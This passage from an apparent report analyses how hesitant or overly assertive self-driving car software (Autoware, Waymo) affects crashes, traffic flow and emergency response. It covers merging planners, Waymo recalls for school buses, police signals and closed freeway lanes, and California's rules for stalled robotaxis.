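An unexpected stop can also cause a crash. This happened in all six runs of two roundabout cases in the Michigan exam. Autoware was already in the roundabout when another car entered beside it without yielding. Autoware got ahead but then braked from about 10 mph to just over 1 mph instead of driving clear, and the other car hit it from behind.

The entering driver should have yielded, so a court or insurer would probably put most of the blame on that driver. In an ordinary rear-end crash, the driver behind is usually at fault, because drivers have to leave enough room for the car ahead to stop. But even when the other driver is at fault, the self-driving car might easily have prevented the crash.

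Surprise makes these crashes more likely. Liu and colleagues cite research in which drivers who expected to brake took about 0.7 seconds to react, while those caught by surprise took 1.5. If two cars are travelling at 30 mph and brake equally hard, the one behind needs a gap of about 9 metres if its driver expects to brake and 20 if the driver is surprised. A driver following at 15 metres would therefore stop in time when the car ahead brakes for a red light, but could hit it if it stopped at a green one.

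People may also leave less room behind self-driving cars. Chung and colleagues describe an analysis of road recordings in which drivers followed automated vehicles more closely and more steadily than human-driven ones. Following closely may be reasonable if the car ahead drives smoothly, but it leaves less room to brake when that car stops without an obvious reason.

Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with an expected one in six for human drivers. The share is higher only because front-to-rear crashes fell less than other kinds, so it does not show that the cars' caution leads to rear-end crashes. Waymo's crash totals cannot be used to measure how often that happens, because they don't record which vehicle hit the other.

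A careful car can avoid many crashes at intersections, but it has less control over whether a distracted driver hits it from behind. To find out whether hesitation contributes to these crashes, researchers would also need to know what the Waymo car was doing just before it was hit. A car hit after braking for no visible reason may have been too cautious, unlike one hit while waiting at a red light.

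### What happens as the fleet grows

The effect on traffic depends on how many cautious cars there are and how they differ from human drivers. Zhang and colleagues note that most proposed models of automated driving are designed to improve traffic flow and simplify the software, while companies prioritise safety, reliability and legal compliance. Simulated automated cars can therefore ease or cause congestion, depending on the following distance the modeller chooses.

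The table shows how this choice affects the number of vehicles an hour one lane can carry as the share of automated cars rises. The calculation assumes that human drivers pass a point two seconds apart and that nobody can overtake.

| Time between an automated car and the one ahead | 10% automated | 50% automated | All automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 1,850 | 2,060 | 2,400 |
| 2 s, the same as human drivers | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
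| 3 s | 1,710 | 1,440 | 1,200 |
| 9.1 s, as for Autoware in the exam | 1,330 | 650 | 400 |

The robotaxis filmed in Phoenix would fall in the second row, at least when leaving a traffic light, and would not change capacity. Autoware's following distance would severely reduce capacity in a busy lane, though other drivers would overtake the car wherever they could.

Delays at turns can grow much faster than the fleet. Take the earlier example of 400 cars an hour turning across 900 vehicles, but mix human drivers (critical gap 4.5 seconds, follow-up time 2.5) with cautious cars (6.5 and 3.5). Combining the capacity formula with a standard formula for queues gives roughly these average delays:

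| Cautious cars among those turning | Average delay, including time in the queue |
|---|---|
| None | 16 s |
| 10% | 21 s |
| 20% | 31 s |
| 30% | 47 s |
| 40% | 89 s |
| 50% | About 6 minutes |

The first few cautious cars delay everyone by a few seconds. Each further increase in their share adds more delay than the last because the queue has less time to clear between arrivals. When their share is just above 50%, cars arrive faster than they can turn, and the queue grows until traffic eases. In practice, rush hour might end before the average delay reached six minutes, and some drivers would choose another route.

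The result also depends on which road the cautious cars are on. A robotaxi on the main road that slows to let someone turn saves that driver a wait but delays everyone behind it. If drivers learn to push in front of robotaxis, they save some time but delay the robotaxis' passengers.

Chung and colleagues tried to simulate how such habits would develop. They estimated the payoffs of cooperative and aggressive lane changes from the Waymo recordings, then let the simulated drivers adjust over many encounters. Cooperation increased regardless of the share of automated cars, contrary to the exploitation argument, possibly because the recordings contained few situations like Chicken. Drivers had little to gain by being aggressive in most lane changes. They might have more to gain at a crowded crosswalk or a one-lane bridge.

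## Making the driving software less hesitant without making it less safe

Shrinking safety margins everywhere is the simplest way to make a self-driving car wait less, but it would also make the car less cautious where it is already not cautious enough, as Autoware was when it had the right of way in a roundabout. Developers have more selective methods. Some planners predict how other drivers will respond to the car, and some test that prediction with small, reversible movements. Others set their margins by measured risk, or learn from recordings of human drivers.

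### Planners that expect other drivers to respond

A conventional planner forecasts where the other driver will go, then fits the car's path around the forecast. Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, took a different approach in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016). For each plan their software considers, it works out how the other driver would respond, and scores the two together:

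best plan = the plan *u* with the highest *R*(*u*, *h*(*u*))

Here *h*(*u*) is the driver's expected response to plan *u*, and *R* measures how good the combined result is for the car. To predict drivers' responses, the researchers recorded people in a driving simulator and inferred what they cared about, such as keeping up their speed and staying clear of other vehicles.

The simulated car used tactics that nobody had programmed. It moved in front of another driver because it predicted that they would slow down. At an intersection, it rolled back slightly to encourage a waiting driver to go first. A planner that treats the other driver's path as fixed would have no reason to do either.

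The weakness is that *h*(*u*) assumes the driver has noticed the car, understands what it is about to do and responds sensibly. A driver looking at a phone does none of these things. More recent planners therefore check for a response before relying on it. The planner that nudged forward in the merging simulations by Qi and colleagues is one example.

### Estimating each driver's style

Some drivers make room for a merging car and others speed up to close the gap. *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that estimates which kind of driver the self-driving car is facing. It models the merge as a game in which the car can merge or yield and the driver on the main road can yield or accelerate.

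The planner scores each combination of the two vehicles' choices on time and comfort, and adds a penalty if both try to go first or both hold back. Comfort depends on how hard a vehicle would have to accelerate or brake. Suppose the car is 110 metres from the merge point at 10 metres per second, and the other vehicle will get there in 12.2 seconds. To arrive two seconds before the other vehicle, the car has to accelerate at 0.15 metres per second squared. To arrive two seconds after it, the car has to brake at 0.32 metres per second squared. Merging first is better for the car on both time and comfort, provided the other driver accepts it.

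Whether the driver accepts depends on a number between 0 and 1 that represents their driving style. A high number means they care more about time than comfort. The planner starts with an estimate in the middle of that range, makes a move and measures the driver's speed. If it predicted that the driver would yield and they accelerated, it raises the bottom of the range. If it predicted that they would accelerate and they didn't, it lowers the top.

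To predict the outcome, the planner assumes that each side drifts towards whichever choice is working better. If *p* is the probability that the car yields, it changes at the rate

*p* × (1 − *p*) × (score for yielding − score for merging).

The same rule applies to the other driver. The planner looks for a pair of choices that the car and the other driver would both return to after a small deviation. If that pair has the car merging and the other driver yielding, the car merges.

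The researchers tested the planner on a simulated ramp beside five vehicles travelling at 10 metres per second. The gap each driver left to the vehicle ahead varied, but averaged one second for aggressive drivers and two for conservative ones. In one scenario, the car sped up after about two seconds to get in front of the third vehicle, whose driver was aggressive. Half a second later, that driver accelerated to keep it out. The car revised its estimate and merged in front of the more conservative driver behind. When the third driver was conservative, the car merged in front of them. When all five drivers were aggressive, the car kept slowing down until it could merge.

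The researchers then ran the first scenario 100 times with their planner and three others based on game theory:

| Planner | Runs with a collision | Average time to collision | Average jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary game with style estimate | 0% | 6.22 s | 0.25 |
| NE-MPC | 0% | 4.51 s | 0.31 |
| SE-MPC | 1% | 5.85 s | 0.31 |
| PGame | 6% | 5.45 s | 0.42 |

Time to collision is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed speed or direction, so a longer time is safer. Jerk measures how abruptly the main-road vehicles had to change their acceleration.

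The new planner did best on these measures, but 100 runs without a collision are consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 3%, which would be intolerable on a real ramp. The simulated drivers also never changed lanes or varied how aggressively they drove. Liu, Guo and colleagues report that one main-road vehicle finished at a higher speed, and they take this as a sign of smoother traffic. That vehicle started closest to the merge point, ahead of where the self-driving car merged in the examples, so its speed is a poor measure of how much the merge disrupted traffic.

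### One merge, worked through twice

A planner can test whether another driver will make room for it while staying safe if the driver doesn't. Suppose traffic in the main lane is moving at 10 metres per second, with 21 metres of clear road between vehicles. A self-driving car five metres long enters a 150-metre merging lane at the same speed. It calculates safe distances with the RSS formula, using permissive settings for itself and cautious ones for the human driver it would merge in front of. It needs about 9 metres ahead, 26 behind and 5 for its own length, or 40 in total.

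A planner that waits for a gap assumes that other drivers will carry on as they are. No gap is close to the 40 metres it needs, so it takes none of them. After 12.5 seconds, the car has 25 metres of lane left and begins to brake, stopping at the end of the lane. From a standstill it still needs a 38-metre gap, so it stays there until the traffic changes.

**Probing and retreating.** The planner picks a gap and tests the driver behind it:

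| Time | What happens | Clear road in the gap | Clear road needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The car signals and lines up beside the gap | 21 m | 40 m |
| 1 s | It edges towards the line but stays in its own lane | 21 m | 40 m |
| 2–3 s | The driver behind slows to 8 metres per second | 22 m | 32 m |
| About 8 s | The gap is now long enough, and the car crosses the line | 32 m | 32 m |

The car needs less room after three seconds because a slower driver can stop in a shorter distance. The driver loses about one second by letting the car in.

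If the driver speeds up instead, the car stays in its lane, slows slightly and tries again with the next driver. If nobody has made room by the time it has to brake, it stops at the end of the lane, as the waiting planner would.

The waiting planner's safety depends entirely on the size of the gap, and the car does nothing until the gap is large enough. The probing planner crosses the line only when the gap meets the same formula, and until then it is safe because it can stay in its own lane. Its prediction that somebody will yield affects how soon it merges but not whether the merge is safe. If it instead crossed the line after three seconds because it expected the gap to keep growing, its safety would depend on that prediction, as safety largely does in planners that commit to a merge once a game-theoretic model predicts that the other driver will yield.

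Probing still carries some risk. A nervous driver might brake hard or swerve when a car edges towards them, and the formula does not count a crash between two other vehicles.

### Creeping forward

Creeping forward at an intersection is the equivalent of edging towards the line in a merge. It lets the car see past obstructions and shows other drivers that it is ready to go. If a car creeps whenever it is waiting, drivers will learn to ignore the movement, so the planner should make it creep only when it is ready to take the next opportunity.

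A creeping car also has to stop before it forces anyone to react. If it sticks out no more than a metre into a lane 3.5 metres wide, a car two metres wide can still get past with half a metre to spare. If it sticks out further, the approaching driver has to brake or swerve.

Creeping is harder to justify around pedestrians than around drivers, who may also feel pressured by it but have a car body to protect them. WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* reports that William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, saw a Waymo car creep forward at a crossing before the person in front of it had reached the other side. The car may have been bound to stop if the person turned back, but the pedestrian had no way to know that.

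### Margins based on measured risk

A planner can also save time by replacing worst-case assumptions with measurements. Suppose a left turn takes 4.5 seconds and an oncoming vehicle is travelling at 15 metres per second. A worst-case planner might assume that the vehicle could accelerate at 3 metres per second squared for the whole turn. The vehicle would then cover 98 metres, so the self-driving car will not turn unless the vehicle is at least that far away, a distance it would take 6.5 seconds to cover at its current speed.

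A risk-based planner uses the errors in its past forecasts. If its errors in predicting arrival times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds, an oncoming vehicle will arrive more than 1.4 seconds earlier than predicted once in a million times. A designer who accepts that risk can let the car turn when the oncoming vehicle is 5.9 seconds away. With 1,500 oncoming vehicles an hour, the gap acceptance formula gives an average wait of 20 seconds at that threshold and 27 seconds at the worst-case threshold.

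Real errors rarely follow a bell curve far from the average. If one driver in 10,000 accelerates hard when they see a car turning, the risk could be 100 times what the designer intended, yet a record of 10,000 turns would have a 37% chance of containing no such driver. Measured margins are therefore most reliable for common behaviour, and rare behaviour still needs some kind of worst-case protection.

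One compromise is to plan for several possibilities at once. Liu, Guo and colleagues mention an earlier method, Branch MPC, that builds a tree of possible futures. The car chooses a first movement that suits all of them and a separate continuation for each, such as one if the other driver yields and one if they speed up. The planner can give the bad branches extra weight without treating the worst one as certain. Yang and colleagues' adaptive planner, which includes a fallback path, is based on similar reasoning.

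Measuring risk can also make a car more cautious. If its forecasts are worse at one junction because of low sun or a bend in the road, it should leave a larger margin there.

### Learning from human drivers

Developers can also train a neural network on recordings of human driving to propose what a person would probably do in the same scene, so nobody has to choose a critical gap. If drivers at a particular kind of junction take six-second gaps, the network learns to take them too. It can also learn behaviors that are hard to write as rules, such as rolling forward slightly to claim a turn.

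A learned planner also picks up drivers' bad habits unless somebody removes them from the recordings, and it may behave strangely in a scene unlike any it was trained on. Liu, Guo and colleagues cite this unpredictability and the difficulty of explaining the network's choices as reasons to be wary of learned planners in safety-critical uses. Crashes are especially scarce in the training data because they are rare in ordinary driving.

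A common safeguard is a separate, simpler program that checks each proposed movement against fixed rules and brakes if the movement fails. Those rules then determine how hesitant the car can get. In the merge above, a learned planner might propose crossing the line after three seconds, when the gap is 22 metres, because human drivers often do. An RSS check with the same settings would reject the movement until the gap reached 32 metres. Unless the planner had also learned to encourage the other driver to make room, the car could end up stuck at the end of the lane, like the car with the waiting planner.

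The check also cannot catch a perception error if it relies on the same perception as the network. If the software has not detected that cones close a lane, both the network and the check will treat the lane as open.

### Waymo's more assertive cars

In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said Waymo needed this to expand in San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt busy streets. According to WDEF, Waymo also sees assertiveness as a way for its cars to blend in and be more predictable.

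People have noticed the difference. One pedestrian told The Wall Street Journal that a Waymo car started accelerating as soon as he had walked past its front. In the Michigan exam, Autoware was usually much slower to move off. Another part of the article, which Human Progress reprinted, describes a San Francisco resident who had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymo cars since May 2024. She used to avoid them for trips downtown, and one had left her stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car. She now finds they drive at least as well as an Uber driver.

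These accounts suggest a real change, but they don't measure it. Waymo has not published waiting times at intersections from before and after the change, or listed which behaviours it changed. Its crash figures are running totals over several years, so they would be slow to show any effect. California's stoppage reports show no recent improvement, but they leave out hesitations that the car resolves by itself, which greater assertiveness should reduce most.

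### A school bus and the duty to keep moving

A Waymo feature shows how trying to keep a car from obstructing others can go wrong. Waymo programmed its cars to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. This is sensible in a city where stalled robotaxis have delayed buses, but when a school bus stops with its red lights flashing, drivers have to stay stopped until the lights go off, because children may be crossing.

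Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that some of its cars stopped for a school bus, then drove on because the software calculated that they might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. The feature that moves cars out of the way had existed for some time without causing this, until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed it while the bus's stop arm was still out.

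Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and knew of no collisions. In November 2025, it updated all 3,067 affected cars so that they would no longer prioritize getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. The update does not seem to have solved the wider problem, perhaps because it corrected only one of several causes. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had failed, and Claims Journal reports that most of the violations under investigation happened after the update.

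The instruction to keep out of the way caused no known violations until the car began to misjudge when it was in the way, so blaming assertiveness oversimplifies the problem. Predicting this more accurately would have prevented the violations without making the car more likely to block a bus.

### Police hand signals

In November 2026, Waymo recalled 4,488 cars because they could obey an officer's hand signal to stop and then enter the intersection without permission, according to 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a Chinese news report based on NHTSA's recall notice. The recall affected software from before 17 September 2026. According to Claims Journal, it followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer who was then temporarily obstructed. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November.

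A likely explanation is that the car lost sight of the officer and no longer took the instruction into account. Suppose an officer holds up a hand at a green light and a bus then passes between them for four seconds. If the software discards the hand signal after two seconds, the car detects a green light and no officer, and goes. If the software keeps the hand signal for a minute, the car waits safely while the bus passes, but it also stays stopped for a minute after the officer has walked away. No fixed time suits both cases, so the software has to determine whether the officer is hidden or has left.

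### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars also kept driving into freeway lanes that construction crews had closed. Waymo described 13 cases in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In April 2026, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes.

Waymo said some cars entered construction zones because they failed to recognize them, and others because they gave too much priority to avoiding a different hazard on the freeway. The June software update improved recognition of construction zones, ranked them higher among hazards and made the car slow down if it might be in one. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

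Rivers, citing the documents for a further recall, reports that Waymo's cars entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, and three times on 9 November. Waymo said that none of these incidents involved a collision or injury. On 11 November, the DMV banned its driverless cars from California's freeways. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), a spokesperson said the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones with workers and equipment despite earlier corrective measures.

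The DMV also cited an incident on Interstate 280, where a Waymo car tried to get past a California Highway Patrol traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, officers zigzag slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back. Most people who have never seen one will guess they should stay behind the police car. The Waymo car apparently treated the police car as a slow vehicle to overtake.

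*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets to "evaluate our performance". That suspension is also the interim remedy for the second November recall, which covers closed lanes. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that before the DMV lifts the ban, it wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

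In these cases, as in the one with the hand signals, the cars showed too little caution. No filing or official statement attributes these failures to Waymo's effort to make its cars more assertive. The June recall covers software dating back to March 2022, which suggests that at least some of the weakness is older than that effort, though Waymo could have made it worse since.

### Why caution is not a single setting

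The same software can be too timid in one scene and too bold in the next because both mistakes often come from misreading what is going on:

| What the car has to judge | Too timid if it gets this wrong | Too bold if it gets this wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Whether another driver will stop | Autoware stops at a green light for a car that is about to stop at a red one | Autoware carries on in a roundabout as another car enters without yielding |
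| Whether cones close a lane | A car stops at cones that leave its lane open | Waymo cars drive into closed freeway lanes |
| Whether an officer is still directing traffic | A car keeps waiting after the officer has left | A Waymo car moves off while the officer is hidden |
| Whether it is in somebody's way | A car blocks a fire engine | Waymo cars drive past stopped school buses |

A simple model shows why adjusting the overall level of caution doesn't solve this. Suppose the software gives every group of cones a score for how likely it is to close the lane. The scores for open lanes average 0 and those for closed lanes average 3, and both vary with a standard deviation of 1. The car stops if the score is above a threshold:

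| Software | Threshold | Stops at an open lane | Enters a closed lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Less cautious | 2.5 | 0.6% | 31% |
| More cautious | 0.5 | 31% | 0.6% |
| Better recognition (closed lanes average 5) | 2.5 | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Better recognition makes a car less likely either to enter a closed lane or to stop at an open one, whereas moving the threshold for stopping reduces one mistake and increases the other. A designer still has to choose a threshold, and should probably set it below the midpoint because entering a closed lane is worse than stopping at an open one. With better recognition, that extra safety adds much less delay.

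A self-driving car can read the scene correctly and still respond badly. If its priorities are wrong, it may avoid something else by driving into a construction zone it has correctly identified. It may also take the right kind of action but too weakly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo cars on faster roads that detected a flooded lane they might not be able to cross, and slowed down without stopping.

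### How to test a remedy

A company that makes its cars less hesitant should be able to show both that they wait less and that nobody is in more danger as a result. It needs both measurements because it could easily improve either one by making the other worse.

The fairest comparison would run the old and new software at the same time on the same streets, with each car assigned one version at random. It would record:

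- how long the cars wait at each intersection or merge, and how long human drivers wait there;
- how many stalls happen, where they happen and how long they last;
- how many vehicles the car holds up behind it;
- how often other people have to brake hard or swerve because of the car;
- near misses and crashes, including crashes between other vehicles that the car helped to cause.

It would also need to record the routes, because a car that avoids every difficult left turn will wait less at intersections but may take longer to complete its trips.

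The benefits of a change would show up long before most of the harms. The table gives the distance each version of the software would have to drive for an 80% chance of detecting a change, at the usual 5% false-alarm rate. It starts from Waymo's reported rates of 4.9 stops with remote help per 1,000 miles and 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, and assumes events are independent.

| Change with the new software | Miles needed with each version |
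|---|---|
| 10% fewer stops with remote help | 0.3 million |
| Twice as many injury crashes | 35 million |
| 20% more injury crashes | 640 million |

Judging by Waymo's stoppage figures, its cars drove about 33 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the drop in stops would be clear in about two days. A doubling of injury crashes would take around six months to detect, and a 20% increase nearly ten years. A larger fleet would shorten these times, but a company could still count the shorter waits as a success for years before it had enough crash data to detect an increase in injury crashes.

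Near misses can fill some of that gap because they are much more common. If there were 100 for every injury crash, a 20% increase would be detectable within about five weeks. But near misses are useful only if they predict crashes, and that relationship may change when a car drives more assertively. A car that passes a pedestrian with one second to spare could have created a danger, or it could have accurately predicted the pedestrian's movement.

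Street tests will also include few of the rare scenes that led to the recalls. Simulations and closed tracks can recreate those scenes in matched pairs, such as an officer holding up a hand and the same officer walking away, or cones that close a lane and cones that only narrow it. The car would pass only if it waited in the first scene of each pair and went in the second. Waymo's software with the school bus fault would have failed such a test, and so would a fix that kept the car stopped for every bus.

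## What operators, cities and regulators can do about stalled cars

It can take years to show that a change to the driving software is safe, and some cars will stall in the meantime. The harm depends largely on how quickly somebody gets them moving or out of the way. That is mostly the operator's job, but cities have information that would help, and regulators can set deadlines.

### Which car to help first

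Spare remote staff would help in a surge, but they are expensive when an operator needs them only a few evenings a year. Keeping 20 extra workers on duty at all hours would take about 175,000 hours of work a year and cost $5.3 million at an illustrative $30 an hour. Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission that it has incident managers on duty around the clock, who can call on more than 100 specialists. These staff should speed up decisions, but Waymo did not say whether they can also respond to the cars' requests for help.

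Operators can reduce total delay by first answering requests from the cars that are holding up the most people. Suppose a worker has three requests waiting and needs 30 seconds for each. The first car is holding up two people, the second is holding up 12, and the third is blocking a bus with 45 people on it. If the worker answers in order of arrival, the delays add up to 80.5 person-minutes. Answering in the reverse order reduces the total to 37.5 person-minutes.

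The order matters even more when robotaxis block one another. Smith points out that some cars may have to be freed before others, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent. A robotaxi with no human drivers directly behind it may be blocking another robotaxi that is blocking a bus. The operator's software should therefore rank each car by how many people it holds up, including those stuck behind other robotaxis. If three cars block one another in a ring, one has to back up before any can leave.

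Waymo has published no results from its new triage system. A worker who knows a bus is waiting may approve a move too quickly. The car can reject an unsafe path, but only if it has detected the danger.

### Parking cars before the queue forms

An operator may lose very few trips by pausing part of its service early. In the earlier example of 829 cars in a blackout, 20 remote workers could answer enough questions to keep about 400 cars moving, while the other 429 stood at intersections. If the operator had parked those 429 at the start, about 400 cars would still have been moving, and hardly any would have blocked the road.

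Parking the cars nearby would also reduce requests for help. In the example, a car that takes ten minutes to reach a depot passes five dark traffic lights and asks for help at one, on average. Sending 429 cars to depots would generate 429 requests, or nearly 11 minutes of work for the whole staff. If each car could park legally within two minutes, there would be only about 86 requests.

The operator has to decide whether to pause service before it knows how bad the outage will be, so some pauses will turn out to be unnecessary. People may also need rides most when the trains have stopped. The operator could instead limit the number of cars so that staff can answer all their questions, which would be less disruptive than suspending the whole service. The evidence for early pauses is mostly reasoning, since nobody has published a comparison of similar emergencies with and without one.

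### Recovery crews

Some cars will not move until a person gets in. On 20 December, people retrieved about 64 Waymo cars in 11 hours, or around six an hour. If each retrieval took an hour, including the drive through jammed streets, six crews could have kept up with that average rate, but the evening peak would have required more crews.

Crews have sometimes been slow to arrive. Two days before the blackout, SFMTA (2025) wrote to the DMV about the state's draft rules, after consulting the city's police and fire departments. It reported waits of up to 90 minutes for company staff, including when several cars were obstructing an emergency operation. If nobody comes, police and firefighters may move the cars themselves. SFMTA objected that they should not have to "serve as valets for disabled AVs at taxpayer expense", and asked the DMV to set a deadline for crews to arrive.

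Conklin (2026) writes in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that California does not require companies to send anyone when their cars cause an obstruction. Conklin lobbies for the state's cities, which support SB 1246, a bill that would set standards for remote staff and local incident technicians. The bill also covers manual override systems and emergency procedures, according to the Senate Committee on Transportation's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026). It was awaiting a vote in the State Assembly in August 2026.

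A deadline for moving stalled cars would require companies to station crews throughout their service areas, which would be hardest on small operators. But it is unlikely to make a robotaxi drive unsafely, because a person moves the car.

### What a city can tell the cars

Waymo's new system for marking blacked-out areas works only if the company knows where they are. A city could publish a live list of failed lights, and the power company could add the boundaries of the outage. This is fairly cheap if the lights already report faults to a control centre. Otherwise the city has to install communications equipment at each intersection.

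Robotaxis could also supply the information themselves. Once a remote worker has confirmed that a traffic light is dark, the operator could alert every car due to pass it in the next few minutes.

The list may be out of date after the power comes back. A car that trusted the list alone might then treat a red light as a four-way stop, so it should always obey a lamp that it can see is lit. Suppose the list is right 99% of the time and the car's cameras miss one lit lamp in 1,000. If these errors are independent, a light that is on the list and looks dark will be working about once in 100,000 times. Without the list, a light that looks dark would be working about half the time on the ordinary day in the earlier example.

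Some traffic lights broadcast their colour and the time until it changes. A car can use this when low sun or a truck hides the lamp, or to judge whether it has time to finish a left turn. The broadcast is less useful in a blackout, because the transmitter also loses power unless it has a battery. A car must not rely on a broadcast green when a police officer is signalling it to stop.

Cities know about many closures in advance because they issue permits for roadworks and parades. California DMV rules already require companies to have a process for updating their maps that considers "reliable public information, when appropriate". Cities can therefore publish closures in a standard format and expect companies to use them. Crews move cones during the day, though, so the cars still have to check the road.

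### Intersections where cars keep getting stuck

If cars repeatedly stall at one intersection, the operator's quickest remedy is to route them around it. Replacing a left turn with a trip around the block might add 500 metres, or about a minute at 20 mph. That is roughly the average wait for a car that needs an eight-second gap in 1,500 oncoming vehicles an hour. The detour therefore takes the passenger almost no extra time, and other drivers no longer have to queue behind the car. However, residents of the side streets get more traffic.

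A city can also add a green arrow for left turns, so the car no longer has to choose a gap in oncoming traffic. This helps human drivers too, but it takes green time from other traffic. If the arrow takes 10 of the 40 seconds that oncoming traffic had, the oncoming lanes lose a quarter of their capacity. That loss would be hard to justify for robotaxis alone.

Either way, somebody has to know where the stalls happen, and operators treat much of that information as confidential.

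### California's 30-second and two-minute rules

The DMV adopted new rules in April 2026, partly to carry out AB 1777, a 2024 state law. The rules give operators 30 seconds to answer first responders, as news reports say. The reports also mention a two-minute deadline to leave a closed area, which is not quite what the rules require.

Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to certify that staff answer calls to a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds. An official near the car must be able to reach staff through its voice link just as quickly. The person who answers must have "situational awareness" of the car, so a general call centre would not be enough. Under this limit, the dispatchers who called Waymo 31 times during the blackout would have waited less than 16 minutes in total for an answer, but the limit does not cover how long it takes to move the car.

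When an emergency official in California sends a company an electronic message closing an area, the company has two minutes to "issue direction to its fleet to leave or avoid" the area. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* incorrectly reported that companies must ensure their cars are out within two minutes. The California DMV said it changed an earlier draft to match AB 1777 after commenters objected that the draft went further than the law.

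The difference matters for safety. A car 500 metres from the edge of the area needs about 75 seconds to get out at 15 mph, and a single red light could make it miss a two-minute deadline. If companies were penalised for missing the deadline, they would have a reason to make their cars hurry past firefighters and hoses. Some pressure to hurry remains, because the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) warns that cars inside the area must exit and that violations may lead to restrictions on the company's permit.

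The official who closes the area also decides how long it stays closed. SFMTA had asked for this because some closures last for days, while others can end before the last responders have left.

The main rules differ in how likely they are to push a car into moving when it should wait:

| Subject | What the company must do | Could it make a car move too soon? |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency phone line and voice link | Answer within 30 seconds | No |
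| Control of a stopped car | Have staff who can immobilize it, let an official move it, or make it move as an official directs | Yes, if the official cannot see everything around the car |
| Emergency closures | Tell its cars to leave or avoid the area within two minutes | Slightly |
| Police notices | Pass each one to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent | Rarely, since most traffic violations involve moving |
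| Immobilizations | Report each quarter the stops in a travel lane that ended with somebody retrieving or driving the car | Possibly, because a stop that ends with a remote worker's advice does not count |
| Permit restrictions | Accept limits on its fleet, area or hours, or put a person in each car | It depends on what the DMV penalizes |

The rule on control of a stopped car is harder to apply than it looks. A Waymo car may not follow the path its remote staff suggest, so a firefighter may still have to drive it away. Nobody can do that in a vehicle with no steering wheel, such as Zoox's. The rule also joins its three abilities with "or", which, read literally, might let a company comply by providing just one of them.

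### Notices without fines

A police notice carries no automatic fine, but the DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke the permit of a company that cannot fix the problem, according to The Washington Times (2026). A company can also lose its permit for failing to report a notice, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). Koopman told ABC7 News (*Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light*) that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company. He thinks what happens after the notice matters more.

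Police could in principle issue a notice for a stall, because California's Vehicle Code forbids stopping in a way that blocks normal traffic unless safety or another law requires the stop. That exception should protect a car that has good reason to wait. But the officer would have to judge whether the stop was necessary, often without knowing what the car had detected.

SFMTA expects the paperwork to discourage officers from issuing notices. The draft form relied on a written account instead of check boxes, so an officer might have to return to the station to complete it. A low number of notices would therefore be weak evidence that the cars are obeying the law.

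The DMV can also restrict a permit without a notice, and can do so immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", as it did for the freeway ban that Kelety reported. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines this as a substantial likelihood of causing or worsening a severe injury. Repeatedly blocking ambulances might qualify, but an ordinary traffic jam would not. For lesser problems, the DMV can cut a company's fleet or hours through its normal procedure.

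### What San Francisco asked for and did not get

Companies certify their own compliance with the 30-second rule, so San Francisco wanted the DMV to check their performance. SFMTA proposed monthly reports showing how many emergency calls staff answered within 30 seconds, one minute, two minutes or longer. The adopted deployment rules do not require these reports.

SFMTA also wanted a light or sign on the outside of the car to show that it would stay stopped. It described a crash near a freeway on-ramp that left injured people inside an overturned vehicle. Five or six self-driving cars had stopped close by, and firefighters had to build barriers because they couldn't quickly tell whether the cars would move. The DMV had dropped the exterior signal requirement from an earlier draft after the industry objected, and the final rules require only an indicator inside the cabin.

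SFMTA objected that, under the definition of an immobilization, a car could wait 10, 20 or 30 minutes for a remote worker without the company having to report it. Two days later, during the blackout, Waymo's cars made 1,593 long stops. Only the 60 or so that ended with somebody retrieving the car could count as immobilizations under the final rules, and some of those cars had parked out of the way.

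The Utilities Commission's reports cover the other stops, so the state has some data on them. But the DMV is the agency that can limit where and when the cars drive, and its own count would have missed most of the disruption.

### A named person in Germany

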